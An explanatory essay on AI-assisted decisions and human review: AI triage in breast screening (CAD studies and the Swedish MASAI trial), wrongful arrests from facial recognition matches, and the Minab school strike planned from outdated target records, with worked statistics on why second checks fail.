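In many programmes two radiologists read every mammogram independently. A consensus conference or an arbitrator may also have to settle the result, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of the German programme. Yao and Chae (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that the second reading doubles the labour, even though the vast majority of women screened have no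 cancer. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists.

Recalling a healthy woman causes anxiety and sometimes an unnecessary biopsy, but missing a cancer can be worse. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, and more women die of them. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* describes the rate of interval cancers as a key indicator of a programme's quality.

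Counting interval cancers helps a programme find errors, but not every interval cancer is an error. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the screening images from 46 such cancers. They judged that 17% had been missed, but they could see no sign of cancer in 41%, so better reading could not have found those.

A programme can also harm a woman by correctly finding a cancer. Overdiagnosis is the detection of a cancer that would never have troubled her. Doctors usually cannot tell which cancers these are, so they offer treatment, and she bears its harms without benefit. A higher detection rate can therefore mean that a programme is saving more lives, overdiagnosing more women, or both.

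### Computer-aided detection in the United States

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and the radiologist decides whether each one needs further examination. The Food and Drug Administration approved CAD for mammography in 1998, but by 2001 American radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, began paying more for CAD. By 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) puts the cost of CAD at more than $400 million a year.

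The early evidence for computer-aided detection (CAD) came from laboratory studies of selected mammograms. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, published after the approval, reports a reader study, in which radiologists read the same images with and without help. Nineteen radiologists read 120 cases, including the earlier mammograms of 31 women who later had interval cancers. They identified the cancer in 42% of readings with CAD and 32% without it. They also recalled 24% of the women without cancer when using CAD, and 17% when not.

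About one case in four in that set had cancer, compared with about one mammogram in 200 in ordinary American screening. If the same changes occurred among 1,000 women, 5 of whom had cancer, a gain of 10 percentage points in detection would find half an extra cancer on average. A rise of 7 points in recalls would bring back about 70 more healthy women.

Lehman and colleagues studied CAD in practice, using records of 625,625 digital screening mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009, about four fifths of them with CAD. They used cancer registries to find out which women were diagnosed with cancer within a year and before their next screening. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the radiologists flagged, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom they did not flag.

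| Result | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

CAD did not improve any of these measures. Radiologists using it found more ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts), with 1.2 cases per 1,000 instead of 0.9. But some of these growths never become dangerous, so it is unclear whether the extra diagnoses helped anyone.

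The study was observational, and clinics that bought CAD might have differed from those that did not. Lehman and colleagues adjusted for the women's age, ethnicity and time since their last mammogram, among other things. They also compared the two sets of readings by 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without CAD. The radiologists' sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it, which suggests that CAD may have led them to miss cancers. The researchers advise caution about this comparison because it covers only a subgroup.

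One likely reason for the disappointing result is the number of false marks. On the most optimistic estimate Lehman and colleagues considered, CAD would help a radiologist find one additional cancer per 1,000 women, but would also place 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on their images. The radiologist has to dismiss almost all of these marks to avoid recalling nearly everyone, and may also dismiss the mark on the additional cancer.

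The absence of a mark may also have reassured radiologists. Lehman and colleagues cite a large reader study by Taplin and colleagues, in which radiologists were less likely to call certain visible lesions abnormal if CAD had not marked them. Inexperience with CAD is a less convincing explanation, because leaving out each radiologist's first year of using it did not change the results.

In a commentary accompanying the study, Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, called for Medicare to stop covering CAD, according to The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*. By then CAD was routine. In the registries that Lehman and colleagues used, the share of screening mammograms that were digital and read with CAD rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012.

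### How the Swedish trial used the software

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial took place within Sweden's national screening programme. Researchers led by Kristina Lång of Lund University randomly split about 106,000 women into two equal groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as usual. In the other, a program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.

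The score determined how many radiologists would read the mammogram. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read each mammogram with a score of 1 to 9, and two read each with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, as CAD had done. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the software never cleared a woman by itself.

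Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 women score 10. Radiologists then make two readings for each of these high-risk women and one for each of the other 900, or 1,100 in all, compared with 2,000 under double reading. That is 45% fewer readings, close to the 44% reduction that the trial found.

The researchers began with a safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, then reported detection for the whole trial, and in 2026 published the final results on interval cancers after two years of follow-up. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) brings the three analyses together.

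| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled (safety analysis) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives (safety analysis) | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The detection rate was 29% higher with AI support (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Recalled women were also more likely to have cancer, so the programme did not find the extra cancers simply by recalling many more healthy women, as the radiologists in the CAD reader study had done.

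### What "non-inferior" means

The trial's main endpoint was the rate of interval cancers. Replacing most second readings with software might have caused more cancers to be missed, so the researchers used a non-inferiority design, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance.

A margin might allow up to 25% more interval cancers, which is a ratio of 1.25 between the two groups. A trial with an upper confidence limit of 1.18 would then pass, because even the worst result reasonably compatible with its data is acceptable. It would fail if the limit were 1.30, even if its best estimate favoured the new method.

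In MASAI the ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, which met the trial's own margin. That range corresponds to between about 62 fewer and about 32 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. The trial therefore ruled out a large increase but did not establish a reduction.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the result as 12% fewer interval cancers, with 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. The count is correct, but a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer that were large or advanced (38 compared with 48). These differences are encouraging, although Sánchez reports them as descriptive.

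Non-inferiority is still a useful result for a programme short of radiologists. Such a programme can adopt the new method without proof that interval cancers will fall, as long as they do not rise appreciably and radiologists are spared a large part of the reading.

### Why the Swedish result supports a stronger conclusion

Random assignment made the two Swedish groups alike apart from how radiologists read their mammograms. Lehman and colleagues had to rely on statistical adjustment to make their groups comparable. The comparison process in the Swedish trial was double reading by radiologists, which Sweden would otherwise have used, so the trial also addressed the choice that screening managers face.

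The researchers also changed the workflow. American clinics generally added CAD to a radiologist's work and left the radiologist to interpret thousands of marks. In Sweden, the researchers used the score to direct the second radiologist to the women most likely to have cancer. The trial therefore tested the score together with a fixed policy for using it (Z in the notation of Raji and colleagues).

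The contrast does not show how much of the improvement came from the workflow, because Transpara is also newer software. The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate* reports that its developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 scans. To separate the effects of the software and the workflow, researchers would have to test the same software both as an addition to ordinary reading and as a way of assigning readers.

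*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a different arrangement, used in an earlier Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result. If the software's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had selected it. This keeps the initial readings independent of the software but does not reduce their number, so MASAI's workload figure would not apply.

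Interval cancers are a better test than the software's accuracy because they also reflect mistakes people make in response to the software. Sánchez describes small experiments in which radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the AI gave wrong suggestions or missed a cancer. If low scores had made the Swedish radiologists similarly careless, some of the cancers they missed would have appeared as interval cancers.

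Researchers cannot observe this effect by running software on old images. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women who had interval cancers. This can show whether the software locates a cancer that radiologists missed, but not whether a radiologist would have acted on the mark. Yao and Chae cite an estimate from a Norwegian study that sending only high-risk scans to a radiologist could cut reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. That estimate also comes from past examinations, and radiologists might read differently when they know the software has already chosen the suspicious cases.

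### Deaths, overdiagnosis and other countries

Breast screening is meant to prevent deaths, which MASAI did not measure. Finding cancers earlier should help some women, and trials of screening have shown that it reduces deaths from breast cancer. But none of the three analyses shows whether AI-supported reading prevents more deaths than double reading.

Nor did the trial measure overdiagnosis, and the higher sensitivity does not settle the matter. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. For the AI group, this gives:

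6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) = 0.805

Now suppose, as an extreme case, that all the extra cancers were overdiagnosed and that the software prevented no interval cancers at all. The rate of interval cancers would stay at 1.76, and sensitivity would be:

6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.76) = 0.784

This is still well above the 73.8% for standard reading, although in this example no woman has benefited.

In the trial, AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but the AI group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. The other 1.2 could be cancers that the programme would otherwise have found at a later screening, or overdiagnoses. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel thinks a genuine benefit is more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Screening is meant to find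 such cancers early, and they differ from the extra ductal carcinoma in situ that radiologists found with CAD. But the size of a cancer does not show how quickly it would have grown. Fewer cancers in the AI group at later screenings would be better evidence of earlier detection.

Lång calls for studies of later screening rounds and of costs, according to Clinical Services Journal's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. Later rounds could also show whether radiologists lose skill when they rely on software. In a colonoscopy study that Sánchez reviews, when doctors worked without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before they began using it routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. That study compared two periods without random assignment, so something else may have caused the fall.

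The radiologists in MASAI had moderate to high experience, and the researchers did not record the women's ethnicity, so the results may not hold for less experienced readers or for every population. Screening differs more fundamentally in the United States, where radiologists usually read alone, so software cannot save labour by removing second readings. American radiologists also recall far more women. In the study by Lehman and colleagues, they flagged about 8% of women without cancer, compared with 1.5% in Sweden. An American trial would have to show how the software affects that rate.

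Studies without random assignment have found similar gains elsewhere, and the European panel cites increases in detection of 17% and 18%. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to use AI-supported screening. It quotes Lång as saying that starting is easy because a region only has to connect the software to its existing systems. CAD was easy to install too, so regions that adopt the new software should also copy the rule for assigning readers and keep counting interval cancers.

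England is testing the newer software on a much larger scale. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the National Health Service has begun recruiting for a trial called EDITH and will invite nearly 700,000 women to take part. The trial will cover 30 sites, according to The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). It should show whether the software also helps outside Sweden.

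## Facial recognition arrests: a second check that repeats the first error

Breast screening programmes have a second radiologist read each mammogram in case the first missed a cancer. American police also check a facial recognition match before they arrest anyone, often by asking a witness or a detective to look at the person the software found. This check is weaker than it seems, because the software picked that person for resembling the culprit.

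### How a search works

Police start with a picture of an unknown person, called the probe, which often comes from a security camera. They compare it with a gallery of named people's photographs, such as booking photos (mugshots) or driving licence photos. The software turns each face into a list of numbers, so that two photos of the same person produce similar lists. It then scores the likeness between the probe's list p and each gallery list g, commonly with a measure called cosine similarity:

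s = (p · g) ÷ (|p| × |g|)

The formula treats each list as an arrow. The score is 1 if the two arrows point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

An examiner reviews the highest-scoring faces, called the candidate list, and may pass one name to a detective as a lead. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after an examiner chose the ninth of 243 candidates returned by a search (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026, *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*). Nathan Freed Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), told CBS News that makers of the software have explained that it "does not and cannot produce matches", only possible leads.

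Police can set a threshold so that the software returns only faces above a certain score and sometimes returns nobody. Without a threshold, it always returns the closest faces in the gallery, even if the culprit is not there. When the culprit is missing, every candidate is a false positive, as *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) points out.

### Accuracy in tests and on police images

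The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measures two kinds of error. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to find them. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return a face scoring above the threshold. NIST often sets the threshold to keep the false positive rate at 0.003, or 3 in 1,000 such searches, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*.

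| Probe image | Threshold | Program and date | Right person missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam | None; the right person must rank first | Keyless, March 2025 | 0.07% |
| Webcam | None; the right person must rank first | Best program, March 2023 | 0.54% |
| Face in profile | False candidates in 0.3% of searches | Best program, March 2023 | 5.89% |

The 2025 figure comes from Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* and covers a gallery of 1.6 million good-quality mugshots. Keyless finished 11th, yet its result would be nearly eight times better than the best result from two years earlier, reported in Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its program had come first in all of NIST's mugshot searches, including one against a gallery of 12 million people, but the announcement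 included no error rates.

Security camera images are often dark, blurred or grainy, and the person may be looking away. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, tested the effect of such flaws by degrading computer-generated faces and searching for them in a gallery of 167. The program missed more correct matches as image quality fell, especially with blur and low resolution. False positives were rarer and peaked when images were close to their original quality. Both kinds of error were more common for women and for Black people, and most common for Black women.

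By contrast, *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) reports that heavy blur or very low resolution can increase false positives. The threshold may explain part of the disagreement. Cuellar and colleagues used a fixed threshold, and a blurred face may score too low against everyone to pass it. If police search without a threshold, a miss is more dangerous because the right person drops down the list and someone else ranks first.

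### False matches in a large gallery

Suppose that a threshold lets through one false match in every million comparisons, the gallery holds ten million people, and the culprit is not one of them. The expected number of false candidates is:

10,000,000 × (1 ÷ 1,000,000) = 10

In a gallery of 100,000 people, the same program would return about one false candidate in every ten searches, on average. Its error rate per comparison is the same, but a gallery of ten million gives it 100 times as many chances to make an error. The faces it returns from the larger gallery also tend to look more like the culprit, since a larger group is more likely to include a close double.

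A stricter threshold would remove most of these false candidates. To limit them to 3 in 1,000 searches of the larger gallery, police would need a false match rate of about 3 in 10 billion comparisons. But a stricter threshold also excludes more correct matches. NIST's tests for criminal investigations therefore use no threshold, on the assumption that a person will review every candidate and reject them all if the culprit is absent.

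High accuracy in these tests therefore does not mean the top candidate is usually the culprit. Suppose 1,000 searches are run without a threshold, and the culprit is in the gallery in 600 of them. If the software ranks the culprit first in 99.9% of those 600, or about 599, an innocent person comes first in the other 401 searches.

### Robert Dillon and Angela Lipps

Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's. An employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran surveillance photos through a facial recognition system, which returned Robert Dillon with a similarity score of 93%, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. The score measures how alike the two images were, not the probability that Dillon was the man. The system uses Idemia's algorithms, though the search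 took place well before the company's 2026 test results.

A restaurant employee then picked Dillon's photo out of a lineup. The police used only the search result and this identification to obtain an arrest warrant, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*. Dillon alleges the police never showed the victim any photographs.

Dillon worked as a crab fisherman and lives in Fort Myers, as he states in the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026). That is more than 300 miles from the restaurant, and he told police he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. A search of licence plate cameras had not found his car nearby, according to the ACLU's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*. The employee had described the man as a regular customer, which is unlikely for someone who lived five hours' drive away. Police arrested Dillon in August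 2024, and he had to pay for bail and a lawyer. Prosecutors cleared him after he sent them text messages indicating that he had worked as usual on the day of the crime.

TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was looking after four young children in Tennessee. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, had obtained the warrant after a facial recognition search wrongly linked her to a bank theft. She spent about six months in jail. Independent records, of the kind banks and phone companies keep, eventually cleared her, according to *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells facial recognition software.

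Lipps is suing Fargo and a detective for $10 million. She alleges that police treated the search result as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, without corroborating it (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). The police deny wrongdoing, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026).

Both are on a list of 14 people wrongly arrested in the United States that Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, published for the ACLU by late April 2026. Argueta and colleagues also include Jalil Richardson, and ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes the arrest of Alain Vizcay Osorio in Kentucky, which brings the total to at least 16. A Jacksonville man whom Payne (2026) calls "Nick" in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* may be another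 case. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives a lower count of at least nine as of March 2026.

Nobody can turn these counts into an error rate, because police rarely have to disclose their searches. Some defendants did not know that facial recognition had contributed to their arrest, according to the AI Incident Database.

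### Why the witness is not an independent check

A photo lineup normally contains the suspect and several "fillers", people the police know to be innocent. If police suspect a man because his car was near the scene, he has no particular reason to look like the culprit, so a witness who picks him adds new information. A facial recognition search removes that advantage because the software selects the person in its gallery who looks most like the culprit, and the witness is then asked to judge the same likeness. A second check adds little if it fails in the same cases as the first, as with the two reviewers described in the opening section, who miss the same errors.

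Argueta and colleagues tested this in an experiment. Participants studied photos of a man and later tried to pick him out of six faces. In some lineups, the researchers replaced him with the most similar other man the software found in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images. The other five faces stayed the same and were less similar to him, ranking 21st to 25th. With larger galleries, participants were more likely to pick the wrong man, and more confident when they did. The researchers used only mugshots of Black men, and studying photos is different from witnessing a crime. But police search galleries of tens of millions of images or more, so the lookalikes in real lineups could be much closer matches.

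The effect on arrests can be large. Suppose that, among 600 culprits and 400 innocent people from the imaginary searches, witnesses pick out 60% of the culprits. Suppose they also pick 6% of innocent suspects who don't especially resemble the culprit, but 40% of innocent lookalikes. Finally, suppose location records rule out 90% of the remaining innocent people and, by mistake, 5% of the remaining culprits.

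| Evidence | Culprits still suspected | Innocent people still suspected | Innocent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search result alone | 600 | 400 | 40% |
| Lineup, no special resemblance | 360 | 24 | 6% |
| Lineup, lookalikes | 360 | 160 | 31% |
| Lineup, lookalikes, then location records | 342 | 16 | 4% |

The lineup with lookalikes reduces the innocent share only from 40% to 31%, although a detective might think it was as strong as the 6% lineup. The location records help much more, because looking like the thief does not make a person more likely to have been at the bank. Phone records, card payments, work rosters, fingerprints and DNA have the same advantage.

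Such evidence can also mislead. A suspect may leave a phone at home or travel in someone else's car, so the absence of Dillon's licence plate did not prove his innocence. If the gallery covers only one county, most candidates will live near the scene, so a local address is weak evidence against any one of them. Police need evidence about the particular place and time of the crime.

### Officers as a safeguard

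Human review of a face search can involve an examiner, a detective and a judge who signs the warrant. The examiner and the detective often only compare faces. Argueta and colleagues cite a study by White and colleagues in which professional examiners were correct about 70% of the time when they compared a probe photo with the eight most similar passport photos. Clothier and colleagues found that newer, more accurate software made the examiner's task harder, because the wrong candidates it returned looked more like the right one. Improving the software can therefore weaken the examiner's check.

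Information can also disappear at each handoff. Yu and Wessler describe how Maryland police came to look for Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. A bank investigator sent a picture of a fraud suspect to an email list, and somebody on the list ran a search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in one county that facial recognition software had identified her, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that she had been "recognized" as a suspect in the first county's investigation, so an unverified search result looked to them like another police force's finding.

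The detectives compared the photos themselves and thought the two women looked alike. They did not check whether Williams could have been in Maryland, although social media posts tagged with her location placed her in Oklahoma. According to Yu and Wessler, they also did not tell the court about the search when they applied for a warrant, so the judge could not ask how reliable it was. Williams was arrested in June 2021 and spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the last charges.

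Many police departments have rules against this, which allow officers to use a search result only as a lead that they must corroborate. The Washington Post examined 23 departments with detailed records and reported in January 2025 that 15 of them had arrested people identified by facial recognition without independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. These departments may not be typical, and some of those arrested may have been guilty. But the finding shows that officers often skipped the check the rules required. In the eight wrongful arrests known at the time, police had not verified alibis or other evidence, according to the OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025), which summarises the Post's report.

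Osorio's case concerns the same gap. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested him for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He alleges that the detective relied on the facial recognition match alone, although department policy forbade it. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". No court has yet decided what the detective did.

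Ben Green argues that such policies are themselves flawed, and that officers who ignore them are only part of the problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 human oversight policies. He found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, but there is little evidence for this, since people often defer to software when it is wrong and override it when it is right. He also argues that these policies make a faulty tool seem safe enough to adopt. When the tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

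Green proposes that before the public or its representatives approve an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. A police department using facial recognition would have to test whether its examiners and detectives reject lookalikes when the culprit is absent. The same requirement could apply to officers who approve military targets.

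The arrests fit Green's argument well, but they cannot show how often human review succeeds. If an examiner rejects every face on a list, or a detective finds a solid alibi, nobody is arrested and the case does not become public. Removing the reviewers would also make matters worse in the imaginary searches, leaving 400 innocent people as suspects. The evidence supports requiring reviewers to use information other than the face.

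### Crimes solved, and the rules in Detroit and Indiana

Police value facial recognition because it can help them identify a suspect from camera footage when they have no name, fingerprint or witness. The New York City Police Department reports that in 2019 its examiners received 9,850 requests and found 2,510 possible matches, including some in 68 murders and 66 rapes. A possible match does not solve a crime, but it can give detectives a lead they might not otherwise have had.

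The technology can also supply a suspect's name when other evidence already points to him. After a gunman killed five people at the Capital Gazette newspaper in Maryland in 2018, police arrested a man in the building who would not give his name. They identified him by searching a state database of photographs. A false match would have given them the wrong name, but they already had strong evidence that the man in custody was the attacker.

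Cuellar and colleagues also defend the technology, provided that police validate and regulate it. They cite a false positive rate of 0.0001% for facial recognition, compared with 0.1% for fingerprint comparison and 1.01% for matching firearms. A rate of 0.0001% is one in a million, the same as in the example above. If this rate applies to each comparison, a search of ten million faces would still produce about ten false candidates. A fingerprint examiner who compares two prints has far fewer chances to make a false match, although searches of large fingerprint databases raise the same problem.

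Detroit has kept the technology but restricted how police can use its results. Under the 2024 settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit, officers may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo lineup. The department also agreed to audit cases back to 2017 in which it had used facial recognition to obtain a warrant, which could uncover past errors. The department's facial recognition searches have fallen by 91% since 2023, according to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). That fall could reflect fewer careless searches, fewer useful ones, or both.

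Under Indiana's law, which took effect in 2026, police who have used facial recognition to identify a suspect must have other evidence that the person committed the crime before they show a witness a lineup. This follows the American Psychological Association's advice that police should have evidence against someone before putting that person in a lineup. Yu and Wessler count at least seven people whom police arrested after lineups tainted by facial recognition. Argueta and colleagues think a law like Indiana's might have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests.

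It would not have covered Kimberlee Williams, because the detectives in her case compared the photographs themselves and did not hold a lineup. Requiring independent evidence for every arrest warrant would have covered her too, as long as the police told the judge how they had found her.

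## The Minab school strike: fast target planning on outdated records

Before arresting Angela Lipps or Kimberlee Williams, police could have checked where each woman had been. American military planners could likewise have checked their target before a missile strike destroyed a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, in February 2026. Their records listed the building as a military site, but recent satellite images or even an internet search could have shown that it was a school.

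### The strike and the number of deaths

The strike was on 28 February, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps navy, and its building had once belonged to the base. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), which carries a Washington Post investigation, describes parents hurrying to collect their children because the bombing had started elsewhere. The exact time of the strike is uncertain. The provincial governor put it at about 10:45 a.m., but Abdollah Karyanipak, who lost two sons aged 7 and 8, said he reached the school at about 11:20 and was waiting outside when the first missile hit.

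The evidence that the United States carried out the strike is strong. The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the neighbouring base that day, and no other country in the war uses Tomahawks. Satellite images also suggest that a precision weapon hit the school around the same time.

Death tolls differ by source. In March, Iranian officials said at least 175 people had died, most of them children. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites Iranian state media for a count of 168 children and 14 adults, 182 in total. But *Protest performance ‘Remember Minab’ held in Tehran* (2026), from Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster, gives the total as 168. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), a newsletter article hostile to the Trump administration,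 draws on a Bloomberg investigation and gives more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. By all these counts, the strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

### Official statements and leaked findings

The US government has said little publicly about the strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in March that the military was investigating and that "we never target civilians". President Trump first blamed Iran, then accepted in July that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause, but doubted that any report could be conclusive. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, said that AI tools were helping his staff sift data and that people would always make the final decision to shoot.

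Almost everything else comes from anonymous officials, many of them describing an investigation that the Pentagon has not published. In March, officials told The New York Times that Centcom officers had set the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which labelled the school a military target. Early accounts differed on what the military thought the building was. One of the Post's sources said the military's records described it as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot target in the same area, but did not know whether the military had confused the depot with the school.

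Later reports agree that the intelligence was old, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because several news organisations may have spoken to the same officials. The satellite images are better evidence, since anyone can compare them with the claim that the building was still military.

### How the record stayed wrong

Between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the building and the base. Satellite images also show that the watchtowers near it disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink.

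An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, adds that officials reviewed the building several times without correcting the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

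The planners' images were reportedly seven years old, which would date them to about 2019, after the fence, the entrances and the sports field had appeared. Old imagery therefore does not fully explain the mistake. Either the images were too poor to show these changes, or nobody checked the images for them.

The military had several ways to catch an outdated record. When DIA data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to update them with newer imagery from another agency. Commanders can also order "target vetting", a check on the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this check on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Centcom ordered vetting.

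CNN's sources describe a more deliberate failure, in which senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date and approved the strikes for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) notes that the alerts were part of the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets. If this account is right, the commanders went ahead even though the process had flagged that its information might be wrong.

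The Pentagon had also cut its civilian protection staff. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, and Centcom's team from ten to one. Such teams help commanders plan strikes and make sure that targets are military sites, according to Michigan Public (2026). Nobody has shown that a larger team would have examined this building. One defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed centre.

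While it was losing staff, the centre built a prototype AI assistant that cut the time needed for a civilian assessment by 97% in an army exercise. But a quick assessment protects civilians only if planners ask for it and act on it, and it can be no better than the records it draws on.

### More targets, more checking

The Maven Smart System is software that Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and documents on one map, marks objects of possible interest, and suggests and ranks targets. Anthropic's language model Claude helps users search and summarise the material.

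*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the US used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what was possible before. It also cites an assessment of army exercises in which about 20 people using Maven matched an Iraq War targeting team of more than 2,000. A former head of the programme recalled that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

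These are large gains in planning, and CSIS argues that they need not reduce the quality of judgement. In principle, analysts who spend less time collecting data have more time to question it. But the figures, which cover speed and staffing, don't show how often the record behind a target was out of date or whether the military used the saved time for checking.

Suppose that 1% of target records are wrong and that a proper check finds 90% of the wrong ones. The expected number of wrong targets left after checking is:

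E = N × r × (1 − c × d)

Here N is the number of targets, r the share with wrong records, c the share of those wrong records that staff check, and d the chance that a check finds the error. If staff can check 100 randomly chosen targets a day, c is 1 for 100 targets and 0.1 for 1,000.

| Targets | Checks | Targets chosen for checking | Wrong targets left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | All | 0.1 |
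| 1,000 | 100 | 100 at random | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 100 | The 100 oldest records | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | All | 1.0 |

If the military has ten times as many targets but does the same number of checks, 91 times as many errors remain. To keep the original error rate, it would need ten times as many checks, and the expected number of mistaken strikes would still be ten times as high.

The third row assumes that eight of the ten wrong records are among the 100 oldest. Warnings about old data make this kind of sorting possible, so overstretched staff can focus on the records where checking is most useful, but only if commanders heed the warnings.

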